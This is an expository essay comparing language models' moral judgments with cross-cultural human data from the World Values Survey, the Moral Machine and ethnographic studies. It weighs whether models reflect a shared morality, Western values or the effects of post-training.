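# Language models' moral judgments: a core shared across cultures, or one culture's morality?

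## The question and the two human datasets behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give moral judgments to people all over the world. Researchers want to know whether these judgments reflect norms that nearly all cultures share, the outlook of Western, English-speaking societies, or something the companies produced when they trained the models. To find out, they have compared the models' answers with those of people in many countries, mainly using data from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values, and the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

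Two of the survey's questions show the difficulty. Interviewers ask how justifiable it is for someone to accept a bribe in the course of their duties, and respondents pick a number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In the German data of the World Values Survey (2023), 1,256 of 1,528 respondents picked 1, and five picked 8 or more. Respondents rate homosexuality on the same scale. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) compares 24 countries and counts answers of 8 to 10 as "justifiable". The share of respondents who consider homosexuality justifiable by that count ranges from 2% in Nigeria and Indonesia to 81% in Sweden, with Germany at 67%.

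A model that rates bribery at 1 or 2 gives roughly the answer that most people in most countries would give, but no rating of homosexuality matches opinion that widely. A rating of 9 is close to the answers of most Swedes and almost no Nigerians. A 5 or 6 may be near the average over all countries, yet fewer than a fifth of Swedes gave an answer that low. Weighting the average by population would move it toward China's, where 7% call homosexuality justifiable.

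Siding with humanity would be possible on the norms that philosophers call *common morality*. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* has been a standard textbook since 1979, use the term for the norms that all morally serious people accept, whatever their culture: do not kill, do not cause suffering, tell the truth, keep promises. Bernard Gert gave a similar list of ten rules in *Common Morality* (2004). He allowed exceptions to each rule and expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing about whom the rules protect, as they do over abortion. Anyone who dismisses dissenters as not morally serious makes the agreement true by definition. A judgment can also be widely shared and still wrong, as the acceptance of slavery by most societies for much of recorded history shows. A survey that finds agreement therefore provides some evidence of a common morality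 but cannot show that the shared judgments are right.

### Training, WEIRD societies and two kinds of answer

A company builds a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict each next word from the words before it. Nobody teaches it right and wrong at this stage, but if writers usually follow "taking bribes is" with words of condemnation, the model learns to give such words a high probability, which is already a kind of moral leaning. *Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. The company trains the model on examples of good answers and on judgments, from human raters or other models, about which of two answers is better. Often it also writes a description of how the assistant should behave and trains the model to follow it. A model's judgment on abortion may therefore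 come from the text, from the company's later choices, or from both.

Studies of moral judgment have tested models both with and without this second stage. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with pretraining only, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model with full post-training. For GPT-2, they compared the probability of a sentence ending in "always justifiable" with that of the same sentence ending in "never justifiable", and did the same with four other pairs of words. OpenAI's interface did not provide these probabilities for GPT-4o, so they asked that model for a number from −1 to +1. Although the two scores look alike, they analyzed them separately because one comes from a tendency in predicted text and the other from an assistant's reply.

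Pretraining text represents humanity unevenly, because English dominates it and people with internet access wrote most of what is on the web. Psychologists had already found a similar problem with their research subjects. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan labeled the societies that supply most participants in psychological experiments WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). According to Mohammadi and colleagues' summary of earlier research, WEIRD societies put individual rights and autonomy first, while many others give more weight to spiritual concerns and duties toward the community. Sexual behavior can therefore seem like a private right in some societies and a community concern in others. But the label is coarse. King's College London found that 44% of Americans call homosexuality justifiable, the same share as in Japan and far below Sweden's.

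A model can also answer two different questions about the same act. Its *default judgment* is the verdict it gives when the prompt names no country, persona or population. A *forecast* is its estimate of how people in a named country would judge. The prompts in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) differ by only one line. They all contain the WVS question and scale, and some add "You are a Chinese national" or "You are an American national". Without the added line, the model's answer is a default judgment, but an answer given in one of these roles depends on what the model has learned about Chinese or American opinion, so it is closer to a forecast. Mohammadi and colleagues asked for forecasts more directly, with sentences of the form "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}".

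The distinction matters because a model can predict a culture's moral judgments accurately without making the same judgments itself. It might estimate Nigerian opinion on homosexuality precisely and still, when a Nigerian user asks for its own view, reply that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality. Good forecasts are evidence of knowledge about cultures, but only default judgments bear directly on whose morality the model applies when nobody tells it whom to speak for.

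### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981. Its seventh wave reached 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022 (World Values Survey, *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file*, 2024). Some model studies rely on earlier releases of the same wave. Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, had data from 55 countries. An eighth wave started in January 2024 and is planned to run through 2026 (University of Michigan, *WVS World Values Survey*), so newer human figures should follow. The national teams aim for representative samples. In the United Kingdom, for example, the polling company Ipsos drew a random probability sample of 3,056 adults. Across countries, the survey uses a mix of face-to-face interviews, telephone interviews, and paper and online questionnaires, and people may be less willing to admit an unpopular view to an interviewer.

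In the moral section of the seventh wave (questions 177 to 195), respondents rate nineteen acts from 1 to 10. Several concern honesty and the law: claiming benefits without a right to them, dodging a fare, stealing, cheating on taxes and taking a bribe. Others concern sex, family and the end of life: homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce, sex before marriage, casual sex, suicide and euthanasia. The rest concern violence, including parents beating their children, husbands beating their wives, terrorism, political violence and the death penalty.

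To compare a model with a country, researchers usually average the country's answers to each question. Germany's answers on bribery average about 1.3. Mohammadi and colleagues rescale the averages to run from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable), which puts Germany's bribery average at roughly −0.93. Before rescaling, they recoded "don't know" and missing answers as 0. If those zeros stay in the average, they lower it, because 0 is below the lowest real answer, and a country where many people decline a delicate question will look more disapproving than it is. A smaller flaw in the German average of 1.3 is that it comes from raw case counts, without the weights that correct a sample to match the population.

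Bribery is an *agreed item*, a question on which country averages lie close together. The highest answers offer some evidence of this, though a maximum is a poor guide to an average. In the World Values Survey's Egyptian, Greek and Cypriot files, the highest answer is 9, so none of the 3,400 respondents called taking a bribe always justifiable. At least one respondent did in each of the Iraqi and Turkish files. The wording of the question probably also contributes to the agreement, because "bribe", "steal" and "cheat" already contain a judgment. People who agree that bribes are wrong may still disagree about which gifts to an official are bribes.

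*Contested items* are questions on which country averages differ widely. The King's College London figures give the share of respondents in each country who answered 8 to 10 rather than the average, but they show these differences well enough.

| Country | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Indonesia | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| China | 7% | 5% | 14% |
| Brazil | 26% | 7% | 41% |
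| Japan | 44% | 17% | 42% |
| United States | 44% | 24% | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 65% | 47% | 63% |
| Germany | 67% | 29% | 57% |
| Sweden | 81% | 74% | 79% |

The Swedish numbers come from the European Values Study, a sister survey that includes the same questions. The gaps between countries vary from question to question. Germans accept homosexuality about as often as Britons do, but accept abortion much less often. Americans are less tolerant of divorce than Brazilians are. The share of people who accept abortion is about twice as high in the United Kingdom as in the United States, and three times as high in Sweden, so a model that matches "the West" on one contested question may not match it on the next.

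Country averages also vary widely. For sex before marriage, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports a variance of 0.219 on the scale from −1 to +1, which is a standard deviation of about 0.47, or nearly a quarter of the scale's length.

Whether cultures agree on a moral question depends partly on its subject. Vauclair and Fischer (2011) found that WVS moral items fall into two groups across cultures: attitudes to dishonest or illegal acts, and attitudes to personal and sexual matters. They concluded that whether morality is universal or relative depends on the issue. Data from more than 40 countries support this. People in cultures that favor individual autonomy over embeddedness in the group are more lenient about personal and sexual matters, but this preference does not explain how lenient they are about dishonesty.

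Opinion on contested items also changes over time. In 1981, 12% of the British public called homosexuality justifiable, and in 2022 the figure was 66%. Approval of divorce rose from 18% to 64% over the same period, while the share who called bribery justifiable barely changed. A model's distance from British opinion on a contested item therefore depends on which year's survey a researcher uses.

### The Moral Machine

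Survey questions let a respondent condemn everything, but the Moral Machine website makes visitors choose between two outcomes. The site opened in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A visitor sees a self-driving car with failed brakes and decides who should survive. In one scenario, the car will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal if it stays on course. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

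Visitors work through dilemmas in sets of thirteen. One is entirely random, and the other twelve cover six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number, gender, age, physical fitness and social status. Three more attributes vary at random in every dilemma: whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the people in danger are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the nine attributes allow about 26 million possible dilemmas.

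Because so many things change at once, no single decision reveals why a visitor made it. A person who saves two girls over one old man may care about age, about numbers or about gender. Awad and colleagues isolate each attribute with the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), a statistic from survey research. For age it is

AMCE = (chance that young characters survive) − (chance that old characters survive),

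with both chances averaged over every combination of the other attributes. An AMCE of 0 means that age made no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that the young always survived.

A made-up example shows how the averaging works. Suppose visitors save the young in 90% of dilemmas where the young cross legally and in 59% of those where they cross against the signal, with equally many dilemmas of each kind. The young then have an advantage of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 in the legal cases and 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 in the illegal ones. The average is 0.49, the same as the AMCE that Awad and colleagues found for age worldwide. An average of that size can therefore combine a strong preference in some circumstances with a weak one in others.

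Worldwide, visitors most strongly favored humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favored women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

Awad and colleagues then calculated all nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and used a clustering algorithm to sort the countries by similarity, which produced three clusters. The *Western* cluster contains North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox traditions. The *Eastern* cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other Confucian societies, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The *Southern* cluster is mostly Latin American but also includes France and several territories with a history of French rule. The Western cluster doesn't quite match the category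 WEIRD, because it excludes France. The same clusters appeared when the analysis included only visitors who had viewed the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in language are an unlikely cause.

Visitors from Eastern countries gave youth much less weight than others did, and visitors from Southern countries gave it more. Southern visitors also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for women and the physically fit. Visitors from all three clusters of countries had about the same preference for pedestrians who cross legally.

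These are mostly differences in how strong a preference is. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) checked the 117 countries ranked on the project's public website and found that visitors from every one of them on balance favored the many over the few, the young over the old and people of higher status over those of lower. The website scales its scores so that the country with the weakest preference gets zero and the one with the strongest gets one. Japan's score of 0.00 on sparing the greater number, compared with 0.68 for the United States, therefore means that Japanese visitors preferred to save more lives less strongly than visitors from any other ranked country, not that they had no such preference. People in nearly all countries also favored female characters, more strongly where women's health and survival prospects were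 better.

We can therefore compare a model with these data on both the direction and the strength of its preferences. On the evidence from Ng and Kasneci, every ranked country favors the young, larger groups and people of high status, so a model that shares these preferences agrees in direction with all of them, and this agreement can't show which country it resembles.

The visitors were volunteers who came across a website and chose to play. Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars, and they warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive. It is hard to know which way this self-selection biases the results. Young internet users in Cairo and Toronto may have more in common with each other than with their grandparents, in which case the experiment understates how much whole societies differ.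 Despite this possible bias, the results still reflect cultural differences found in independent data. Across 72 countries, the further a country is from the United States in its WVS answers, the further it tends to be in the Moral Machine (a rank correlation of 0.49).

The dilemmas also simplify by removing uncertainty. Characters are known to be children or doctors, and the car is certain to kill the group it hits. No driver or machine on a real road would know this much.

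The data show which choices people prefer, but that doesn't establish what a car ought to do. For example, every ranked country shares a preference for sparing people of high status, which few moral philosophers would defend. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that a vehicle must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. This contradicts the preference for sparing younger people, one of the three strongest in the worldwide data. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) use the same decisions to test models in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They treat the decisions as a description of human responses and say that they do not prescribe how a system should act.

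### Three views of what models' verdicts reflect

The *shared-morality view* is that models trained on the writing of many peoples have learned the norms those peoples share. If so, models should condemn bribery and theft, as nearly everyone does. Contested items have no common norm to learn, so models' default judgments on them should be moderate or hedged, or should vary from question to question without consistently favoring any one region. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, models should lean in the directions that countries share.

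The *Western view* is that the models' verdicts reproduce the morality of WEIRD societies, especially English-speaking ones, because those societies wrote most of the training text. Both views make the same prediction for bribery, so a model's agreement with humanity on such items doesn't favor either one. The two views differ on contested items, where the Western view predicts ratings of homosexuality, abortion and divorce near the averages of the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, and far from those of Nigeria or Indonesia. It also predicts Moral Machine preferences about as strong as those of the Western cluster. American and British publics differ a good deal on abortion, so the predicted ratings span a range.

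According to the *post-training view*, the companies' training has produced a set of norms that no population holds. A model would again give bribery a low rating, perhaps a lower and more uniform one than any real public gives. On contested items, its answers could fall outside the range of the English-speaking countries. For instance, it might accept abortion more readily than the average Briton does, or decline to rate it. It might also refuse to weigh a person's status or fitness in the car dilemmas, although people everywhere do. This view also predicts that a model's answers will change when the company post-trains it, which can be tested without human data.

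## The view that models have learned a morality shared across cultures

The shared-morality view depends on two claims: that people in different cultures share some moral norms, and that a model can learn those norms from text that comes mostly from a few countries. Anthropologists and psychologists have good evidence for the first claim, at least for a limited set of norms. The second follows from simple arithmetic, but only under assumptions that real training may not meet.

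### What people in different cultures agree on

The broadest evidence comes from ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living in a society. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used them to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Using game theory, they predicted that people everywhere would consider seven kinds of behavior good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

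Curry and colleagues searched the records of 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The archive's compilers had chosen these societies from six world regions in a way that limits how many could have copied their norms from one another. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms and coded whether each one described any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of others, but seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

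A result this uniform raises doubts about the coding. Two of the three authors did the first round of coding, and they counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, often disagreed with them about whether a paragraph contained a relevant moral judgment, especially on dividing resources. But the coders never disagreed about whether a judgment was positive or negative. Stricter coding would therefore leave fewer than 962 judgments without producing many counterexamples.

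It is less clear how common each norm is. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 90% of the societies, but approval of dividing disputed resources in only 15%. Some norms are probably missing from a society's records only because ethnographers didn't write them down, since longer records also contained more of the seven norms.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) covered more societies by replacing the human coders with a program that counts words. The researchers compiled lists of words and phrases for each behavior, such as "fealty" for respect and "split the difference" for fairness, and applied them to 9,653 paragraphs on ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60. The table gives the share of societies in which each method detected each norm.

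| Behavior | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (word lists add generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing resources | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

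The program usually overcounts. Among the paragraphs that people had already coded, it assigned 579 to family duties where the human coders had found 138, and 469 of the 579 were false alarms. It also can't distinguish a passage that praises loyalty to family from one that condemns it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program makes similar errors in both groups of societies, so the true figures for the other 196 are probably close to those for the 60. This is reasonable, but it means the larger study is more an extrapolation from the smaller one than an independent confirmation of it.

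Ethnographers mostly describe norms in general terms. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, instead gave 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website three specific cases, in ten languages. In each case, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a bystander sacrifices one:

- In *Switch*, he can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person.
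- In *Loop*, the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the person on it stops the car.
- In *Footbridge*, he has to push a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

Averaged over countries, 81% of participants chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

Participants in different countries agreed on which sacrifice is worse, but not on whether to push the man. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than Chinese or Japanese participants were, and the drop in willingness from Loop to Footbridge varied considerably between countries. The participants were also more alike than the populations of their countries. Of the about 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education.

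People in different cultures also rank their values in similar ways. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten broad values, among them benevolence, security, tradition and power. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) reported that in 83% of samples from many countries, the ranking of these values correlated at 0.80 or more with a ranking common to all cultures. Benevolence usually comes first and power last. They explain the common order by what any society needs to function.

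Important differences can remain even with a correlation of 0.80. If one country ranks tradition ninth and another ranks it fourth, but both put the other nine values in the same order, the correlation between their rankings is 0.82. People in the two countries would probably still disagree about many family matters.

The common ground also leaves out much of what divides countries. In a comment published with the article by Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere moralize sex and the treatment of the dead, which he argued cooperation can't explain. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual norms may turn out to regulate cooperation between partners, relatives or rivals, but they agreed that sexual morality is still poorly understood. Homosexuality, abortion and divorce, the contested items in the World Values Survey, belong to this area. A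 model that had learned all seven norms would therefore still have no shared norm to apply to abortion.

### How skewed text could still teach shared norms

English-speaking countries supply far more than their share of training text, which may seem to rule out a shared morality from the start. A simple formula shows why it doesn't. Let m_ci be the average rating that people in country c give to act i on the survey's scale from 1 to 10, and let w_c be the weight of that country's text in training, with all the weights adding up to 1. If the model's verdict M_i is the weighted mean of the countries' views, then

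M_i = Σ_c w_c × m_ci.

Suppose every country gives the act the same rating, m. The weights sum to 1, so the verdict is also m, even if one country supplies 99% of the text.

Where countries differ, the weights matter. Let H_i be the verdict under a fairer set of weights, v_c, such as equal weights for all countries. The error due to the skew is

M_i − H_i = Σ_c (w_c − v_c) × m_ci.

This error is at most the share of total weight that the skew shifts between countries, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. The skew can therefore change the verdict more when countries' ratings differ more.

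The following example uses invented numbers for three countries, which supply 80%, 15% and 5% of the text.

| Act | Country A (80%) | Country B (15%) | Country C (5%) | Mean weighted by text | Mean with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a bribe | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.475 | 1.7 |
| Divorce | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7.25 | 5 |

For bribery, the text-weighted mean is 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 1.7 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 1.475, which is 0.225 below the equal-weight mean. For divorce, the same skew produces an error of 2.25, ten times as large, because the countries' ratings are ten times as far apart.

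Defenders of the shared-morality view can therefore use the formula to answer the objection that a model trained mostly on English text can learn only the morality of English speakers. On bribery, a model that learns what English speakers think also learns what nearly everyone thinks. But on divorce, the formula gives a verdict close to country A's rating, which is what the Western view predicts if A stands for the English-speaking countries. Defenders of the shared-morality view can restrict it to items on which countries agree. Otherwise they need a further reason to expect moderate verdicts on the rest, such as that models learn to hedge when their sources conflict.

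The formula also wrongly treats text as a sample of opinion. People rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted, and those who write most are not typical of their countries. If writers everywhere were one point more lenient about bribery than the public, the model would be one point too lenient. Agreement between countries would not rule out this error, because all their texts would share it.

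A model doesn't have to average the countries' ratings. If it gives the answer best supported by its training text, it will rate divorce at 8, like country A, and its rating won't reflect the views of B and C. The weight given to each country may also change with the topic or the language of the question. None of this makes much difference for bribery, because the countries' ratings all lie between 1.4 and 2.0, so any mixture of them does too.

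Post-training is a more serious problem, because it can change verdicts on agreed items too. We can represent it by adding a term p_i for the shift that the company's training causes:

M_i = Σ_c w_c × m_ci + p_i.

A company that trains its model to condemn dishonesty firmly might lower the model's rating of bribery to 1, below the ratings from all three countries. It might also train the model to stay neutral on divorce, which would bring that rating back toward 5. So a model that condemns bribery may have learned to do so from the world's writing, from its developer or from both, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. The near-identical answers of American and Chinese models leave the same uncertainty.

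### The lessons models draw from stories

A survey question names the act to be judged and supplies a rating scale. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, let people and models choose the norm themselves by asking for the moral of a story. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from Wikipedia, one for each of 14 pairs of a language and a country, and machine-translated each summary into all the other languages. Three people from each language group wrote a moral for each story, 588 morals in all. GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and five smaller models did the same task. Wu and Piper prompted the models to answer as a native speaker from the country in question, so the results are closer to predictions of what such a speaker would say than to the models' default judgments.

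Wu and Piper measured how similar any two morals were in meaning, using software that converts sentences into numbers. The morals GPT-4o and Gemini gave were closer to the morals people gave than those were to each other. This is consistent with the models giving something like the average of many people's interpretations. For example, if three people answer 2, 5 and 8, their answers are 4 points apart on average, but a model that answers 5 is only 2 points from them on average.

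Both models also varied less from language to language than people did. When writing morals for one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o's morals in Hungarian and Japanese both praised self-sacrifice, while a German reader and a Dutch reader wrote about fate.

Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural diversity, but that is uncertain given their human data. The similarity between people's morals averaged 0.42 across languages and was only about 0.01 higher within the same language, so most of the variation was between individuals rather than languages. The human morals came from different people, whereas a single model wrote the morals in all 14 languages, and any single author would probably return to favorite themes. Comparing a model's answers across languages with its repeated answers in one language would help distinguish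 a loss of cultural diversity from the repetition expected of a single author.

The content of the morals is more relevant to the shared-morality view. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini label which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. By both models' labels, the machine-written morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people's morals did, and they neglected rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. We would expect this from a model that has learned mainly what cultures share. But neglecting the rarer values also loses differences between cultures, because earlier research found that cultures differ most in how far they endorse the less popular values.

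The labels call for some caution because they come from the same two models that wrote the machine-written morals. GPT-4o labeled 36% of the human morals, but only 3% of the machine-written ones, as containing none of the ten values. Gemini's figures were 5% and 0.1%. Some of the difference may therefore come from how explicitly the machine-written morals state a value.

In a survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, readers in all 14 languages generally preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, even people from their own country and language. Lessons with such wide appeal may express shared values, but readers may also have rewarded fluent writing. Training a model on people's preferences would also encourage safe, agreeable lessons, whether or not the model had learned them from the world's literature. The study supports the claim that models favor widely shared values, but it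 does not establish where they learned to do so.

### Shared values and disagreement about cases

People can agree that one should be fair but disagree about what is fair. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two other commentators on the article by Curry and colleagues, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a joint payment. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. An ethnographer could truthfully report that both valued fairness.

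Agreement on respecting property conceals even larger disagreements. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies differ considerably in who may own what, and even in whether people may own each other. Their instructions to coders describe the norm as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society can follow it and still rob outsiders. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of the Bedouin in which stealing an enemy's cattle is a source of pride. A chatbot with users on both sides of such a conflict would need a rule for whose property the norm protects.

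Societies that share values may also rank them differently. In another comment, the philosopher David Wong recalls that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who also valued both family and justice, taught that a son should follow righteousness over his father when the two conflict. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a norm was present, but they had the impression that some societies rank family above the group and others do the reverse.

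Historical conditions may help explain such differences. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that universalist values, which apply to strangers as well as one's own people, were more prominent in groups that traded with other communities and used money.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, also looked for disagreement about particular cases. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview play people from ten countries and judge whether the values in 500 question-and-answer pairs on public issues were appropriate. No two personas agreed on as many as 90% of the pairs, and the German and Russian personas agreed on fewer than 70%. But these figures measure disagreement between Gemini's simulations of people from those countries, and only a survey of real people could measure how much they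 actually disagree.

Defenders of a shared morality can reply that people also agree about many specific acts, such as taking a bribe. In the supplement to their article, Curry and colleagues list an earlier study in which people from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia judged a set of antisocial offenses. The participants largely agreed on how far to tolerate each act, how severely to punish it and which acts were worse. The trolley cases are even more specific, and participants from 42 countries ranked them in the same order.

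Proponents of this view also have a reply about priorities. The common ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found is a ranking of priorities, though a loose one. Curry and colleagues also found 18 passages in which two of their seven values conflicted, most often family and group. In each passage, the ethnographer described a conflict between two goods and did not report that people considered either of them bad.

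This reply works well for acts to which one shared norm clearly applies, such as an official taking a bribe, but less well for the questions on which people most need advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a brother's theft already believes that theft is wrong and that brothers should help each other, and wants to know which matters more. If countries answer that question differently, it is a contested item, and the verdict again depends on the weights in the training text. A model could have learned every norm on the list of seven and still resolve conflicts between them as an American would.

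## The view that models carry Western, English-language morality

According to this view, models tend to settle moral conflicts as an American, or at least a Westerner, would, because Westerners wrote most of the models' training text. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) call this "WEIRD in, WEIRD out." Their co-author Joseph Henrich helped coin the term WEIRD. The researchers object to reports that models answer like "humans", because psychology varies so much between societies that the comparison means little unless we know which humans are meant. They expect billions of people to find much of models' output on morality and politics "bizarre and outlandish."

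Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, argue more narrowly that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, tends to express the values dominant in the United States. They are value pluralists, who hold that equally basic values can conflict without any higher value to decide between them. People deliberate over such conflicts, but a language model, they argue, produces whatever is most probable, so its output usually reflects the value that dominates its training text.

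### From internet access to company rules

The explanation begins with unequal access to the internet. Johnson and colleagues cite figures from around 2021, when about half of the world's people used the internet, including 97% of Northern Europeans but only 29% of Africans. Access also depends on income. In the United States, 86% of people earning under $30,000 a year were online, compared with more than 98% of those earning over $50,000.

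But internet access explains only part of the imbalance. China had 854 million internet users, about a fifth of the world's total, yet Chinese languages made up 4.6% of the web and English 44.9%. Atari and colleagues point out that AI companies can also collect some people's writing more easily than other people's.

English made up an even larger share of GPT-3's training text, at 93%, with French second at 1.8%. Developers of the leading chatbots rarely publish such figures now, so recent numbers come mostly from open projects, and they are lower. The training text for *MrBERT* (2026), a multilingual model that analyzes text rather than writing it, contains 6.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is 67% English and 9% Spanish, and all the other languages listed are European. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for software that splits text into tokens, used models trained on a mix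 of 37% English web pages and 33% text in thirty other languages, with mathematics and code making up the rest. The mix has 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, an imbalance that *TokEval* describes as typical of real datasets.

Chinese developers don't necessarily use a wider range of languages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter Chinese model for which the multilingual text added to the Chinese and English made up only 4% of the training text, and half of that 4% was in Romance languages. The developers found that lower-quality text in some languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could considerably reduce the model's scores on Chinese and English tests. This gives a company a practical reason to use little such text.

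Adding text in other languages to the training data doesn't always add the views of the people who speak them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is the largest open collection of training text for many smaller European languages, but all of its 4.8 trillion tokens, in 36 languages, were machine-translated from 155 million English web documents.

The people who rate answers during post-training can also influence a model's values. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, were mostly young and college-educated. Many were White or Southeast Asian, and almost none were over 65. In an earlier OpenAI project that adjusted GPT-3's values, 74% of the evaluators were White and 77% were between 25 and 44. Even a modest majority among raters could matter, since Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that models trained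 to answer opinion questions directly became more one-sided than their training data. But raters also follow the company's instructions, so their ratings may not reflect their own opinions.

Companies write those instructions, and many of the leading ones are American. In the project on GPT-3's values, OpenAI's researchers wrote sample texts in line with American and international human rights law, and acknowledged that their perspective was centered on the United States. But a company's nationality is a weak guide to its models' values. According to Tunguz (2026), when *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave nearly the same answers, while two DeepSeek models differed widely from each other.

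All this makes Western verdicts likely, but skewed text does not by itself show that the verdicts are skewed. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) tested PaLM, a 2022 Google model trained mostly on English text. On the survey's question about having homosexuals as neighbors, PaLM's answers were closest to those of Russians and Vietnamese and furthest from those of the Dutch. This is a single question, and PaLM's answers to another one changed when the wording changed slightly. Still, nobody would have predicted this result from the language of the training text, so researchers have to measure the verdicts themselves.

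### The measurements in "Which Humans?"

Atari and colleagues used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with 94,278 respondents from 65 nations after cleaning. They asked OpenAI's model the same questions and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as a national sample provides. After further cleaning, 262 variables remained. They call the model only "GPT", but their manuscript is dated 22 September 2023, so the results describe a system more than three years old.

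One analysis put all the variables on a common scale and grouped the nations and GPT by similarity. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a group containing Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

The main analysis had two steps. For each country c, they calculated a similarity score,

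s_c = correlation, across all questions, between GPT's average answers and country c's average answers.

They then compared these scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States, which Muthukrishna and colleagues had published for 49 of the nations in 2020. The correlation between similarity and distance was −0.70, so people in countries culturally further from the United States tended to give answers less like GPT's. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity between countries (0.70² = 0.49). The correlation hardly changed when they used only the countries' ranks (−0.72), and it remained strong when they allowed for the similarity of neighboring countries.

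This is good evidence that GPT's answers resembled those of people in WEIRD countries, but weaker evidence of why. Muthukrishna and colleagues had calculated their distances from earlier World Values Survey answers. If GPT answers the survey much as Americans do, countries whose people answer it differently from Americans will almost automatically be less similar to GPT. The figure of −0.70 is therefore mostly another measure of the same resemblance.

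The similarity scores also reflect the pattern of answers, not their level. Suppose GPT averages 3, 5 and 9 on three questions, and a country averages 1, 3 and 7. The correlation is 1, although each of the country's averages is two points lower. On the survey's moral questions, a two-point gap could be the difference between tolerating an act and condemning it.

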